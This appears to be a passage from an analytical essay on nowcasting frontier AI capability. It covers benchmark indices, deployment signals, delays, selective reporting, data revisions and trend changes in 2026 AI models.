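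The match is encouraging but weak, because staff reported their own figure and the equal weights are assumed. With a weight of 0.7 on labour, the ninefold requirement drops to about fivefold. The formula is more useful for estimating the overall pace from the reported gain in labour, because large errors in what staff report become smaller errors in the estimate. Ignoring the growing difficulty of new ideas, a threefold gain in labour would raise the pace to 1.4 times the old one, and a twelvefold gain would raise it to 2.2 times.

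A company can have a reason not to exaggerate how much AI speeds up its work. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a doubling of the rate of progress plausibly due to AI counts as "dramatic acceleration", a threshold for concern. In August the company said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher factor plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

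Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so it may have reported its honest view. But METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A nowcaster has to consider which document a figure comes from, because the same figure can help a company sell shares in one document and trigger a safety threshold in another.

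### Paid work: the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) falls between a benchmark and deployment data because it tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that professionals had already been paid to complete. The score is the share of projects on which judges found the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort when it announced the model in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

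The testers assign the projects, so prices and habits, two terms in the deployment equation, don't affect the score. With 240 projects, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points, far too small to explain the rise. The test still omits parts of paid work, such as winning clients and agreeing on what they want.

The ECI's S-shaped curve gives a rough estimate of the test's sensitivity. The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, an increase of 3.3 in log-odds. At its usual rate, the frontier would have gained about 15 ECI points in that time, which implies a slope of 0.22, close to ARC-AGI's 0.21. The test is therefore near its most informative range now, but at the same pace the best score would pass 80% in about seven months.

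The gap between the two Claude models is larger than this slope would predict. Fable 5.2 is 2 points above Opus 5.5 on the AECI, and at this slope 2 points would raise a score of 21% to about 29%. The AECI and ECI scales differ, and Fable's effort setting may have raised its score, but the test may also measure a skill that the index misses.

Scores on realistic work also depend heavily on how it is graded. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two leading models, scored 65%, about three times its result on the Remote Labor Index. The study's rubric gives partial credit, whereas a freelance client needs the whole job done. If a job had four independent requirements and a model met each with 65% probability, it would meet all four only 18%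 of the time.

### Leads, lags and incentives

These signals differ in the period they describe, in when they become public and in the interests of whoever reports them.

| Signal | Period | Made public | Relation to public frontier | Reporter's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | End of November | By 4 December, from anonymous sources | Lags | Inflate |
| Muse accounts | About six weeks to mid-October | 21 October | Lags | Inflate |
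| Code written by Claude | September | October | May lead | Mostly inflate |
| Research led by Claude | August | September | May lead | Mixed |
| AECI growth in METR's study | Year to October | 5 November | May lead | Mixed; outsiders did the analysis |
| Remote Labor Index | Models available in November | 9 November | Moves with it | Publish good results |

A company's data on its internal use of a model gives outsiders early evidence of the model's capabilities only if the company publishes the data before releasing the model. If staff start using a model two months before its release and the company publishes its automation figures a month late, outsiders get this evidence one month before the release. Revenue can't provide such early evidence because customers can't buy unreleased models.

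Employment statistics probably lag the most. In Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, METR's Joel Becker points out that these statistics describe the economy as it was some months ago, while much of the progress in software engineering is only a few months old. The lack of a visible effect on British and American jobs is therefore weak evidence about current models.

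### Card payments and business surveys in GDP nowcasts

Central banks also use imperfect data on behaviour, because good data arrive late. *A look into the factor model black box* (Bańbura and Rünstler, 2011) measured how much each kind of series contributed to forecasts of euro area GDP. Surveys would seem nearly worthless if every series were published on the same day, but both surveys and financial data added important information to the figures on output once the calculation allowed for their earlier publication.

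Card payments data improve nowcasts most when the economy changes suddenly. *Macroeconomic Predictions Using Payments Data and Machine Learning* (Chapman and Desai, 2023) found that Canadian payments data, combined with non-linear methods, improved the accuracy of nowcasts by up to 40%, with larger gains during the pandemic. The payments data contributed little in periods of low or normal growth. Some of the 40% improvement came from the non-linear methods, so payments data alone would probably help less.

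Deployment data might follow the same pattern in AI. They would add little in months with many good benchmark results, and more when the leading benchmarks have saturated or a company is using a much stronger model internally.

Card data have a diffusion problem too. If consumer spending grows by 2% while the share paid by card goes from 50% to 52%, card payments rise by about 6%. Economists can correct for this because official figures on retail sales and consumption arrive later and show how far card payments have diverged from spending. No official figure separates the effect of better AI from that of wider adoption. The nearest substitute is to run a test such as the Remote Labor Index on the models that customers were using at the time, and to attribute to capability only the part of the rise in use that the scores can explain.

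Researchers might learn more from staff reports by borrowing the method of business surveys, which ask the same firms every month whether activity has risen or fallen. That question is easier to answer than how many times more productive AI has made someone since 2024. Business surveys also average the firms' answers, so a single firm gains little by exaggerating. A survey of frontier laboratories would mostly lose this protection, because there are so few of them that each company's answers would strongly affect the average.

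## Late, selectively reported and revised data

A nowcasting model can work with late and missing figures if its users know why the figures are late or missing. Statistical offices make this easy by fixing their publication dates in advance, but AI companies publish most of their evidence when they launch a product. The companies choose both the date and the contents, and testers may correct the results later.

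### From training to independent testing

The delay in AI data builds up as a company finishes training a model, its staff start using it, the company releases it, and outsiders test it. Usually only the release has a precise public date.

Outsiders can sometimes infer that a model's pretraining ended weeks before its release. 机器之心 lists a pretraining loss of 0.250 for both Mythos Preview, from April 2026, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. The equal values suggest that the two models share their pretraining, which would then have ended more than five weeks before Fable 5 came out. Epoch AI had an index value for Fable 5 by 1 September, 12 weeks after its release. The same dataset includes Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google had released only 19 days before 1 September, so independent results can arrive much faster.

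Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 9 November as the release date for Claude Fable 5.2. The company's engineers had already used the model for difficult software migrations, so internal use began earlier. Outside testing can also happen before release. METR evaluated Opus 5.5 before it was released, and according to the notes *Epoch AI*, both METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before it came out.

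Kaplan's post of 4 December gave outsiders a rare look at the stages before a model's release. The table compares Anthropic's three unreleased models with the best Claude model listed as released by the same month.

| Month (2026) | Released model | AECI | Unreleased model's AECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
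| November | Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

By September, Anthropic had a model with a higher index value than the one it released in November. No public Claude model had matched the September model when Kaplan's post appeared, so public Claude models were at least nine weeks behind.

The November gap of 6.9 points is harder to convert into time because released and unreleased models improved at different rates. Released models gained 9.5 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, or 1.9 a month, which makes the gap equal to 3.6 months of progress. The unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November, or 3.5 a month, and at that rate the gap would be two months.

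These figures cover one company and use an index built mostly from internal benchmarks that outsiders can't rerun. Anthropic had no index value for OpenAI's unreleased model. A month on the chart could mark the end of training, the first internal use or the date of a test. Kaplan confirms that the November model is the strongest Anthropic uses internally, so it was more than an experiment.

Outsiders learned of the August model more than three months late, and only because Kaplan decided to respond to OpenAI's disclosure with a similar one. Nobody outside Anthropic knows when or whether it will publish more internal figures.

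A nowcaster could still correct for the average delay:

internal frontier ≈ public frontier + monthly gain × delay in months

If the gain is 1.9 points a month and the delay is three months, the correction is 5.7 points. If the delay has a standard deviation of one month, this variation adds 1.9 points of uncertainty.

An estimate of the delay between training and release would be too short if it used only recently trained models that are already public. Suppose a company releases half its models one month after training and half after five months, for an average delay of three months. Among models trained in the past three months, only the quick releases are public, so an analyst who averaged those would estimate a delay of one month. Statistical methods can correct for this, but they need the dates when training ended.

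### When a filter can skip a missing figure

The Kalman filter skips missing figures. This is safe if, given the data the model already has, the chance that a figure is missing doesn't depend on its value. Statisticians call such data "missing at random". A benchmark score that a company has seen and decided not to publish probably doesn't meet this condition.

Suppose a nowcaster predicts that a new model's capability is 150, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a benchmark measures capability with an error that also has a standard deviation of 2 points. The Kalman gain is then 0.5. The model's developer runs the benchmark but publishes the result only if it is above 150.

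- Half the time, the company publishes. The surprise averages 2.3 points, and the filter correctly raises the estimate by an average of 1.1.
- The other half of the time, the filter skips the gap and leaves the estimate at 150. The right estimate would be 148.9, because the result must have been below 150.

Averaged over many models, the nowcast is about 0.6 points too high. Additional benchmarks don't remove this bias. If a model's true capability is 150 and the company publishes only the results above 150, the published results average 151.6. As more results accumulate, the estimate approaches 151.6 and its uncertainty band narrows around that value instead of 150.

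The remedy is to add an equation for the probability that a result is published. Suppose companies leave out 80% of disappointing results and, for lack of time or interest, 30% of good ones. If good and disappointing results are equally common, a missing result has a 73% chance of being disappointing (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3)). The estimate when a result is missing should then be about 149.5. Nobody knows the real percentages, so a nowcaster would have to try several and show how much the estimate changes.

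Companies may also withhold strong results. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's Pachocki writes that publishing the company's loss figures took some consideration because they show competitors where it stands. A missing score for a released model is therefore mild evidence of weakness, but missing data on an unreleased model could easily hide a large advance, so a nowcaster should model the two cases separately.

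### Gaps that evaluators create

Independent testers don't have the same motives, but they have limited time and money and tend to test the leading models first. One example is FrontierMath, whose original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, in November 2025 the organization made the limit on how much text a model could process per problem ten times higher, because models were increasingly reaching it. It then retested a selection of recent, high-performing models.

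Models outside that selection kept the scores they had achieved with a tenth of the budget. Part of the apparent progress from old models to new ones may therefore come from the larger budget. The budget's effect would be smaller if the old models rarely reached their limit, which is plausible because Epoch AI raised the budget in response to newer models.

A less harmful case occurred in January 2026, when Epoch AI corrected a Tier 4 problem and retested only the models that had scored over 10% on the tier. A filter can largely ignore the missing retests, because Epoch AI chose which models to retest using scores already in the dataset. Some weaker models might have solved the corrected problem, but that would have raised their scores by only about 2 percentage points (one problem out of 48).

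Estimating an untested model's score from its other scores can also go wrong. First Proof (2026) tests AI systems on research mathematics. Its third round, in October, was the first to include a system built on an open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Kimi K3's ECI was 157.3 in Epoch AI's September data, compared with 155.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, so a single-factor model would have predicted a slightly better result for Kimi K3. Instead, all of the Kimi K3 system's submissions contained major errors, and reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro.

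The two models' 90% intervals on the ECI overlap, and ten problems are a small test. Still, if evaluators leave out open-weight models because they expect them to do badly at hard mathematics, the missing scores aren't random, and estimates of them from general benchmarks will be too high.

### Published successes and unpublished failures

Mathematics provides clear examples of selective reporting, because, as the mathematician Terence Tao said in a 2026 lecture, "successes are announced and failures are not." In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found with Claude Fable 5, and in August OpenAI published AI results on ten more problems. These results show that AI can solve important open problems, but not how often it does so.

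In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom measured success rates by giving five AI models the same 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. This low rate is consistent with the announced proofs, because Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty, and a company may try many more problems or spend far more on each. Nowcasters can use an announced proof as evidence of what AI can do at least once, but they need tests that report every attempt to estimate the success rate.

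Companies also choose the settings used to test models. 机器之心 reports that, for the AECI chart, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in public ones. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. Settings could account for this three-point gap, since extra reasoning alone raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 4.4 points in an early version of the ECI.

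OpenAI's own FrontierMath results for o3 and o3-mini weren't comparable with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI says the results may differ because OpenAI used better supporting software, more computing power per answer, or a different set of problems (180 instead of 290). OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems. None of this proves that OpenAI's scores were wrong, but a nowcaster who combined both sets of results without marking their source would mistake a difference in testing for a difference in capability.

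Other results stay private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability. METR saw more than the public did, but a nowcaster outside the company could not use those results in a model.

It is unclear how much selective reporting inflates general indices, because Epoch AI's comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks could rule out only a very large effect. The problem is probably worst in the first days after a release, when people most want a nowcast and the company's chosen scores may be the only ones available.

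Independent testing can err in the other direction, by understating a model's score. When Gemini 3 Pro came out, Epoch AI had trouble connecting to Google's servers and marked an answer as wrong if at least ten retries failed. This happened on 3 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. The model scored 19% (9 problems), but would have scored 25% if it had solved all three. For xAI's Grok 4, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, so its score of 2% could have been as high as 19%.

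The dataset should record a failed connection as missing, not as a wrong answer. Epoch AI handled the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 better, drawing a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3 and retrying each until the model finished. The other problems were left out at random, which made the score less precise but not biased.

### Why published figures change

A data vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date. Vintages matter for testing a GDP nowcast because BEA revises its estimates of GDP growth by an average of 1.1 percentage points, nearly half the standard deviation of GDP growth.

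AI figures are revised for a wider range of reasons. Some revisions simply correct the accounting, like the one that lowered OpenAI's reported revenue, while others change how something is measured.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| New scores | A model takes more benchmarks, and Epoch AI refits the whole index |
| Corrected benchmark | Epoch AI replaced FrontierMath v1 with v2 in June 2026 |
| New method or settings | METR's correction in March 2026 lowered recent time horizons by up to 20% |
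| Changed benchmark set | The ECI grew from 41 benchmarks to 59 |
| Corrected model details | Epoch AI moved the date of the June 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro from 17 June to 5 June |

Even a change of date matters for a fast-moving series, because at 14 points a year the frontier gains about half a point in 12 days.

The correction of FrontierMath was much larger. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had found apparently fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, the corrected version addressed errors in 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Between the notice and the correction, users knew the scores were wrong but not by how much. A nowcaster could have increased the benchmark's noise variance to reduce its weight until the new scores arrived.

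Epoch AI rescales the scores of models tested only on the old version, using error rates of 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4. If 43% of the problems are faulty, a perfect model could score only 57%, so Gemini 3 Pro's 38% on Tiers 1–3 becomes 0.38 / 0.57 = 67%. The rescaling assumes that the model got no credit on the faulty problems and would do as well on corrected versions of them as on the rest. For models tested on both versions, the index uses only the new score.

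The correction raises every model's score, so it mostly lowers the index's estimate of the benchmark's difficulty. But it raises higher scores more, with a score of 38% rising by 1.2 in log-odds and a score of 10% rising by only 0.65, to 18%. Unless the benchmark's estimated slope changes enough to offset this, the correction increases the best models' lead.

### Gemini 3 Pro in two vintages

Two of Epoch AI's analyses include their underlying data, so readers can track individual models. The earlier dataset covers models released up to December 2025, and the later one dates from 1 September 2026. The table gives ECI values with 90% intervals.

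| Model | Earlier dataset | Later dataset | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 (151.54–158.38) | 153.06 (151.28–155.05) | −0.93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.88 (149.75–156.61) | 151.73 (150.48–153.35) | −1.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 (148.95–156.95) | 153.31 (151.68–155.05) | +1.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.93 (146.57–152.57) | 149.97 (148.00–152.68) | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | no value | 155.07 (153.04–157.24) | |

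Gemini 3 Pro's value fell by 0.93 points, and its interval became 45% narrower. It led GPT-5.2 by almost 2 points in the earlier data and is slightly behind in the later data. The estimated frontier for the end of 2025 also rose, from 153.99 to 155.07, because the later data includes a value for GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released on 11 December. A December estimate of 154 for the frontier would have looked almost exactly right at first and about a point too low nine months later.

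The average absolute change was 0.66 points among the ten highest-ranked models in the earlier data, excluding GPT-5, whose value is fixed. That is about 17 days of progress at the frontier's usual rate, so the index seems fairly stable as a measure of level.

Rates of change are less stable, and they are the fairer comparison with GDP growth. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, the frontier gained 3.99 points in the earlier dataset and 3.06 in the later one. The revision lowers the annualised pace from 14.1 points to 10.8, although neither model changed. Such revisions also affect trend estimates.

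The two datasets aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI fitted the earlier one with additional models from before 2023. It found that including them barely changed the rankings. New benchmarks, the FrontierMath correction and nine months of new scores probably mattered more, but the published values don't show how much each contributed.

O'Keeffe and Petrova's method for GDP could separate these effects. An analyst would start with the old data and code, then add the new scores, the corrected scores, the new benchmarks and any new method one at a time, recording the index after each. The order can affect the results, because a new score on a faulty benchmark has a different effect before and after the correction. The analyst should therefore use the same order every time.

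### What an archive should record

This exercise requires an archive in which nobody overwrites old values. For each score, it should record the model version, the benchmark version, who ran the test, who paid for it, the settings (including reasoning level, token budget and tools) and the number of attempts that failed for technical reasons. It should also record the test date, to show which period the score describes, and the publication date, to show when a nowcaster could have used it.

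Every date should have a source too, because secondary reports are sometimes wrong. 机器之心 puts the launch of Fable 5.2 in September, two months before Anthropic's announcement. At the usual rate of progress, a trend based on that date would be off by more than 2 ECI points for that model.

A dataset should record why each missing score is missing. "Not yet tested", "connection failed", "tested but not published" and "no longer available" have different implications for the score, and a blank cell doesn't distinguish between them. Outsiders can fill in most of these labels, but only the companies know which tests they ran but didn't publish. They could reveal this by publishing a list of planned tests before a model is ready.

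Parts of such an archive already exist. Epoch AI numbers the versions of FrontierMath and dates each change. Its database of AI models also has a changelog, but this covers changes to documentation and presentation, not earlier estimates of training compute. The code for the ECI is in a public repository, according to Epoch AI, so anyone with the old scores could rerun old versions of the index.

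First Proof publishes an unusually complete record, including problems, human and AI solutions, source code, referee reports, costs and system logs. Its timing is also more like a statistical office's. It tested the systems for its third round between 2 and 5 October, held the review on 8 and 9 October and published the results on 14 October. It has already scheduled the next round for the first half of January 2027.

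The archive should also keep every published nowcast unchanged, as the Philadelphia Fed does for the ADS index, together with its uncertainty band and the data and code used to produce it. A dated copy of a few hundred AI models' scores would take up very little space, and nobody can reliably reconstruct one after the old values are gone.

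## Uncertainty bands, changes of trend and tests against later data

GDPNow's published errors go back to 2011, so anyone can check how far its estimates usually miss. No estimate of frontier AI capability has a comparable record. The closest is a trend that Epoch AI fitted to the ECI using data from 1 September 2026, which gives a value and a 90% band for each week to the end of the year. Several leading models have come out since then, so a small test of the trend is possible.

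### What the published bands include

An estimate of the frontier can be wrong because a model's benchmark scores are few and noisy (index error). It can also be wrong because the next leading model is better or worse than the trend for its release date (scatter), or because the pace of progress has changed (trend change).

Claude Fable 5, for example, has an ECI of 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8 that covers only index error. For a new frontier model released on the same day, 9 June 2026, the trend gives 162.0, with a 90% band of 158.9 to 166.9. The band is wider because it also includes scatter around the trend.

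| Published range | Example | Index or test error | Scatter | Trend change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI of one model (90%) | Claude Fable 5: 159.3–165.8 | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly gain of the frontier (90%) | Interval around 14 points a year | Yes | No | No |
| ECI of the next frontier model (90%) | 9 June 2026: 158.9–166.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| METR time horizon (95%) | Claude Opus 4.6: 5.3–66 hours | Yes | No | No |

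The trend is a straight line fitted to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Fable 5. To build the band, Epoch AI made 500 versions of the index from resampled data and fitted a line to each. It then added the typical distance between the models and the line, using Student's t-distribution, which has thicker tails than a normal distribution to allow for small samples.

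Using the central index values, the 13 models typically lie 1.2 points from the trend line. That scatter alone would give a band of about 2 points on either side. The band for 3 December runs from 3.6 points below the trend to 6.2 above it, so most of its width comes from index error. This is expected, because index error grows with distance from GPT-5, the upper anchor of the scale.

The interval for the yearly gain is too narrow for a different reason. It covers only how much the slope varies across the 500 versions of the index, but a slightly different set of releases would also have changed the slope. By the usual regression formula, scatter around the fitted line alone makes the slope uncertain by about 1.1 points a year in either direction.

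When two models are compared, their index errors partly cancel because the same benchmarks and anchors affect both. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives direct comparison as one benefit of the new method. If each model's value has a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors are independent, the difference between the values has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, that falls to 1.3 points. A nowcaster can therefore be fairly sure that the frontier has moved without being sure of its level.

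### A worked nowcast

This example combines Epoch AI's trend with one invented benchmark score. Suppose a new frontier model comes out on 3 December 2026 and the nowcaster has seen no data since 1 September. The trend gives 168.8, with a 90% band of 165.2 to 175.0. A normal distribution with a 90% band that wide has a standard deviation of 9.8 / 3.29 = 3.0 points.

The invented benchmark has a difficulty of 170, a slope of 0.10 and noise of 0.08 at a score of 50%. The new model scores 55%.

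1. Predict. The expected score is 1 / (1 + exp(0.10 × (170 − 168.8))) = 47%.
2. Compare. The news is 55% − 47% = 8 percentage points.
3. Convert. Near the expected score, one point of capability adds 0.10 × 0.47 × 0.53 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The news is therefore worth 3.2 points of capability. The noise in the score is also about 8 percentage points, or 3.2 points of capability.
4. Weight. The Kalman gain is 3.0² / (3.0² + 3.2²) = 0.47.
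5. Update. The estimate rises by 0.47 × 3.2 = 1.5 points to 170.3, and its standard deviation falls to √(9 × 0.53) = 2.2. The new 90% band is 166.7 to 173.9.

The conversion treats the S-shaped curve as a straight line near the expected score. This does no harm here, since a calculation with the curve itself also gives 170.3. The assumptions about the benchmark matter more:

| Assumption | Estimate | Standard deviation |
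|---|---|---|
| As above | 170.3 | 2.2 |
| Difficulty known only to within a standard deviation of 2 points | 170.0 | 2.3 |
| Noise of 0.16 instead of 0.08 | 169.4 | 2.7 |
| Two such benchmarks, both at 55%, with independent errors | 170.8 | 1.8 |
| The same two benchmarks, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 170.5 | 2.0 |

The normal distribution is also an approximation, because Epoch AI's band extends further above the trend than below it. A distribution with the same asymmetry would raise the estimate somewhat.

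A model's strengths in particular fields could have a larger effect. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a general index of 166, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. On the invented benchmark, such a model should score about 50% if the questions are mathematical and 35% if they are about software. That difference is nearly twice the surprise in the example.

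The standard deviation of 2.2 is probably too small. The trend and the benchmark's difficulty are on the same scale, and if noise in the anchors has stretched that scale, both estimates are too high. A new score measures the model's ability only relative to the benchmark's difficulty, so it can't correct an error shared by both estimates.

### The trend against the models of late 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Two days later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it had set a new ECI record of 174, higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have implied. For 9 November, the September trend gives 167.9, with a 90% band of 164.4 to 173.9. The model was about 6 points above the trend, or five months ahead of it. Epoch AI rounded the score to a whole number, so the announcement doesn't show whether it fell just inside or just outside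 the band.

The earlier autumn models were closer to the trend, although their values changed after publication. Jaeho Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 a value of 164. By 23 October it was 166, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with it, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic's chart lists Fable 5.1 under August, when the trend rose from 164.0 to 165.2, so the first value is at the bottom of the trend's range for that month and the second is above it. GPT-6 Astra's value also rose, from 166 to the same value as Claude Opus 5.5.

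These revisions make the November result harder to interpret. If new data or methods have raised the values of all the top models by about 2 points since September, a trend refitted today would also be higher, and Fable 5.2 would be about 4 points above it. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method in 2026. If the September trend came from the old method and the November score from the new one, the change could explain part of the gap.

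Suppose that in September a nowcaster gave a 20% chance to a change of trend that would put the November frontier 5 points higher. With a standard deviation of 3 points, a score of 174 is 7.4 times as likely if the trend has changed as if it has not, and the probability of a change rises to 65%. With a longer upper tail like the one in Epoch AI's band, it rises only to about 49%. If, in addition, 2 of the 174 points came from revisions, it would be about 30%. The 20% and the 5 points are invented, and other values would change these results, but the effect of the revisions would remain large.

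The chance of seeing a result above the band also depends on how many models could have broken the record. If four leading models each had an independent 5% chance of landing above a 90% band, the chance that at least one would do so is 19%. One result at the edge of the band is a reason to look closely at the next model, but not yet to discard the trend.

### The change of pace in 2024

Nowcasters can learn from one earlier change of trend. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether AI capabilities had accelerated, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2.

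Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third was a line with at most one break, which an algorithm placed. Four others curved smoothly upwards at different rates, and the last was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how well the curve predicted later models. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and repeating the test until it reached the end of the data. The main score was the prediction error over the six months after each cutoff. This test is more demanding than comparing how well the curves fit the whole history, because a flexible curve can fit past noise and then predict badly.

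Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. In one, it interpolated day by day between record-setting models, so that a company could not appear to speed up progress just by releasing models more often. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On these, the two separate lines predicted best overall, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and a rate two to three times as fast afterwards. Several of the upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study could not establish an exact growth rate. The single straight line did best on WeirdML V2, but that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

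Even this test includes some hindsight. In June 2024, nobody could have known to fit a separate line to reasoning models, because the first ones came out three months later. The New York Fed's reconstruction has the same problem with its pandemic factor. The six-month windows also overlap, so a few unusual models can affect many of the errors.

Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The 90% band around the slower trend suggests how soon a nowcaster could have noticed the change. OpenAI's o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, was 4 points above that trend but inside the band. o1, released on 17 December, scored 142.7, 3.5 points above the band's upper limit. So the evidence became clear only three months after the release of the first reasoning model.

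A nowcaster who kept using the slower trend would have underestimated scores by more with each release. That trend gives about 143 for 23 April 2026, but GPT-5.5 Pro, released that day, scored 161.7. A better estimate of the old slope would not have prevented this error, because the old slope no longer applied.

The date of the change depends on the choice of curve. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1-mini came out, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. When o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the other line. If the earlier analysis required the two lines to meet, this jump could explain the April date. Extended backwards, the lines cross in February 2024, although there may have been no change then.

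### One company's trend or the industry's?

OpenAI made 10 of the 13 models on the reasoning trend, Google made two and Anthropic made one. nostalgebraist therefore argues that the frontier's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's. Before 2024, Anthropic had been improving somewhat faster than OpenAI. OpenAI then accelerated and overtook the others. Anthropic caught up only after its own acceleration, which nostalgebraist dates to late 2025, and it has been improving faster than OpenAI again since then. On this view, the frontier could now speed up because a faster company has taken the lead, even if neither company has accelerated a second time.

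This suggests fitting a line for each company and taking the highest, but the result for Anthropic depends heavily on how the line is fitted. In the September data, the company's best score rose from 150.0 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 162.5 for Fable 5 in June 2026, or 23 points a year. Extending that rate from Fable 5 gives 172 for 9 November, close to the actual 174. A regression through all five of the company's record-setting models in that period gives 18 points a year and a forecast of 168, no closer to the actual score than the industry trend's forecast.

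The two methods give different results because Fable 5 scored nearly 5 points above the previous Claude record, set 12 days earlier. A line through the endpoints counts the whole jump as lasting progress, while the regression counts part of it as scatter. Five models are too few to tell which is right.

### Could the acceleration be an artefact?

The ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index all show an acceleration, but Epoch AI points out that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than three independent results would be. Answers in programming and mathematics are easy to check automatically, which makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

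The tests may also have changed in a way that exaggerates progress. Suppose a model's chance of completing each step of a task rises from 90% to 95%. On a one-step task, its success rate rises by 5 percentage points. On a task that requires it to complete 20 steps, the rate rises from 12% to 36%. Long tasks therefore separate models more sharply than short ones. If researchers move from short tests to long ones just as reasoning models arrive, steady improvement can look like acceleration.

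The ECI's statistical method allows for this in principle by giving each benchmark its own slope, but the correction works only if the benchmarks' S-shaped curves differ in nothing but slope and difficulty. METR's method gives each AI model a single slope for tasks that range from seconds to many hours, so it could produce a similar distortion when models move from the short tasks to the long ones. If it does, the two methods would agree partly because they share a flaw.

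WeirdML V2 is one benchmark, so its lack of acceleration fits this explanation. The result also fits Epoch AI's explanation that reinforcement learning did not focus on tasks with few attempts and no outside tools, and therefore can't show which explanation is right.

An artefact would be a weaker explanation for the jump between models released at almost the same time. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o has an ECI of 129.4, and o1, released four weeks later, has 142.7. A gradual change in the kind of tests researchers write can't explain why one model does better than another on the same tests, though it can affect how many points that advantage is worth. The artefact is therefore more likely to have exaggerated the later slope than to have created the whole change.

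A direct check would be to refit the index using only benchmarks that existed before September 2024 and were still far from their ceilings. If progress on those accelerated by a similar amount, new benchmarks could not be the cause of the acceleration. The same check, with a later cutoff, would help interpret Fable 5.2's score.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year on software tasks like METR's. The median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the trend since 2019 would have given somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because progress might have sped up.

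By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Cotra's new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if one that long could be measured.

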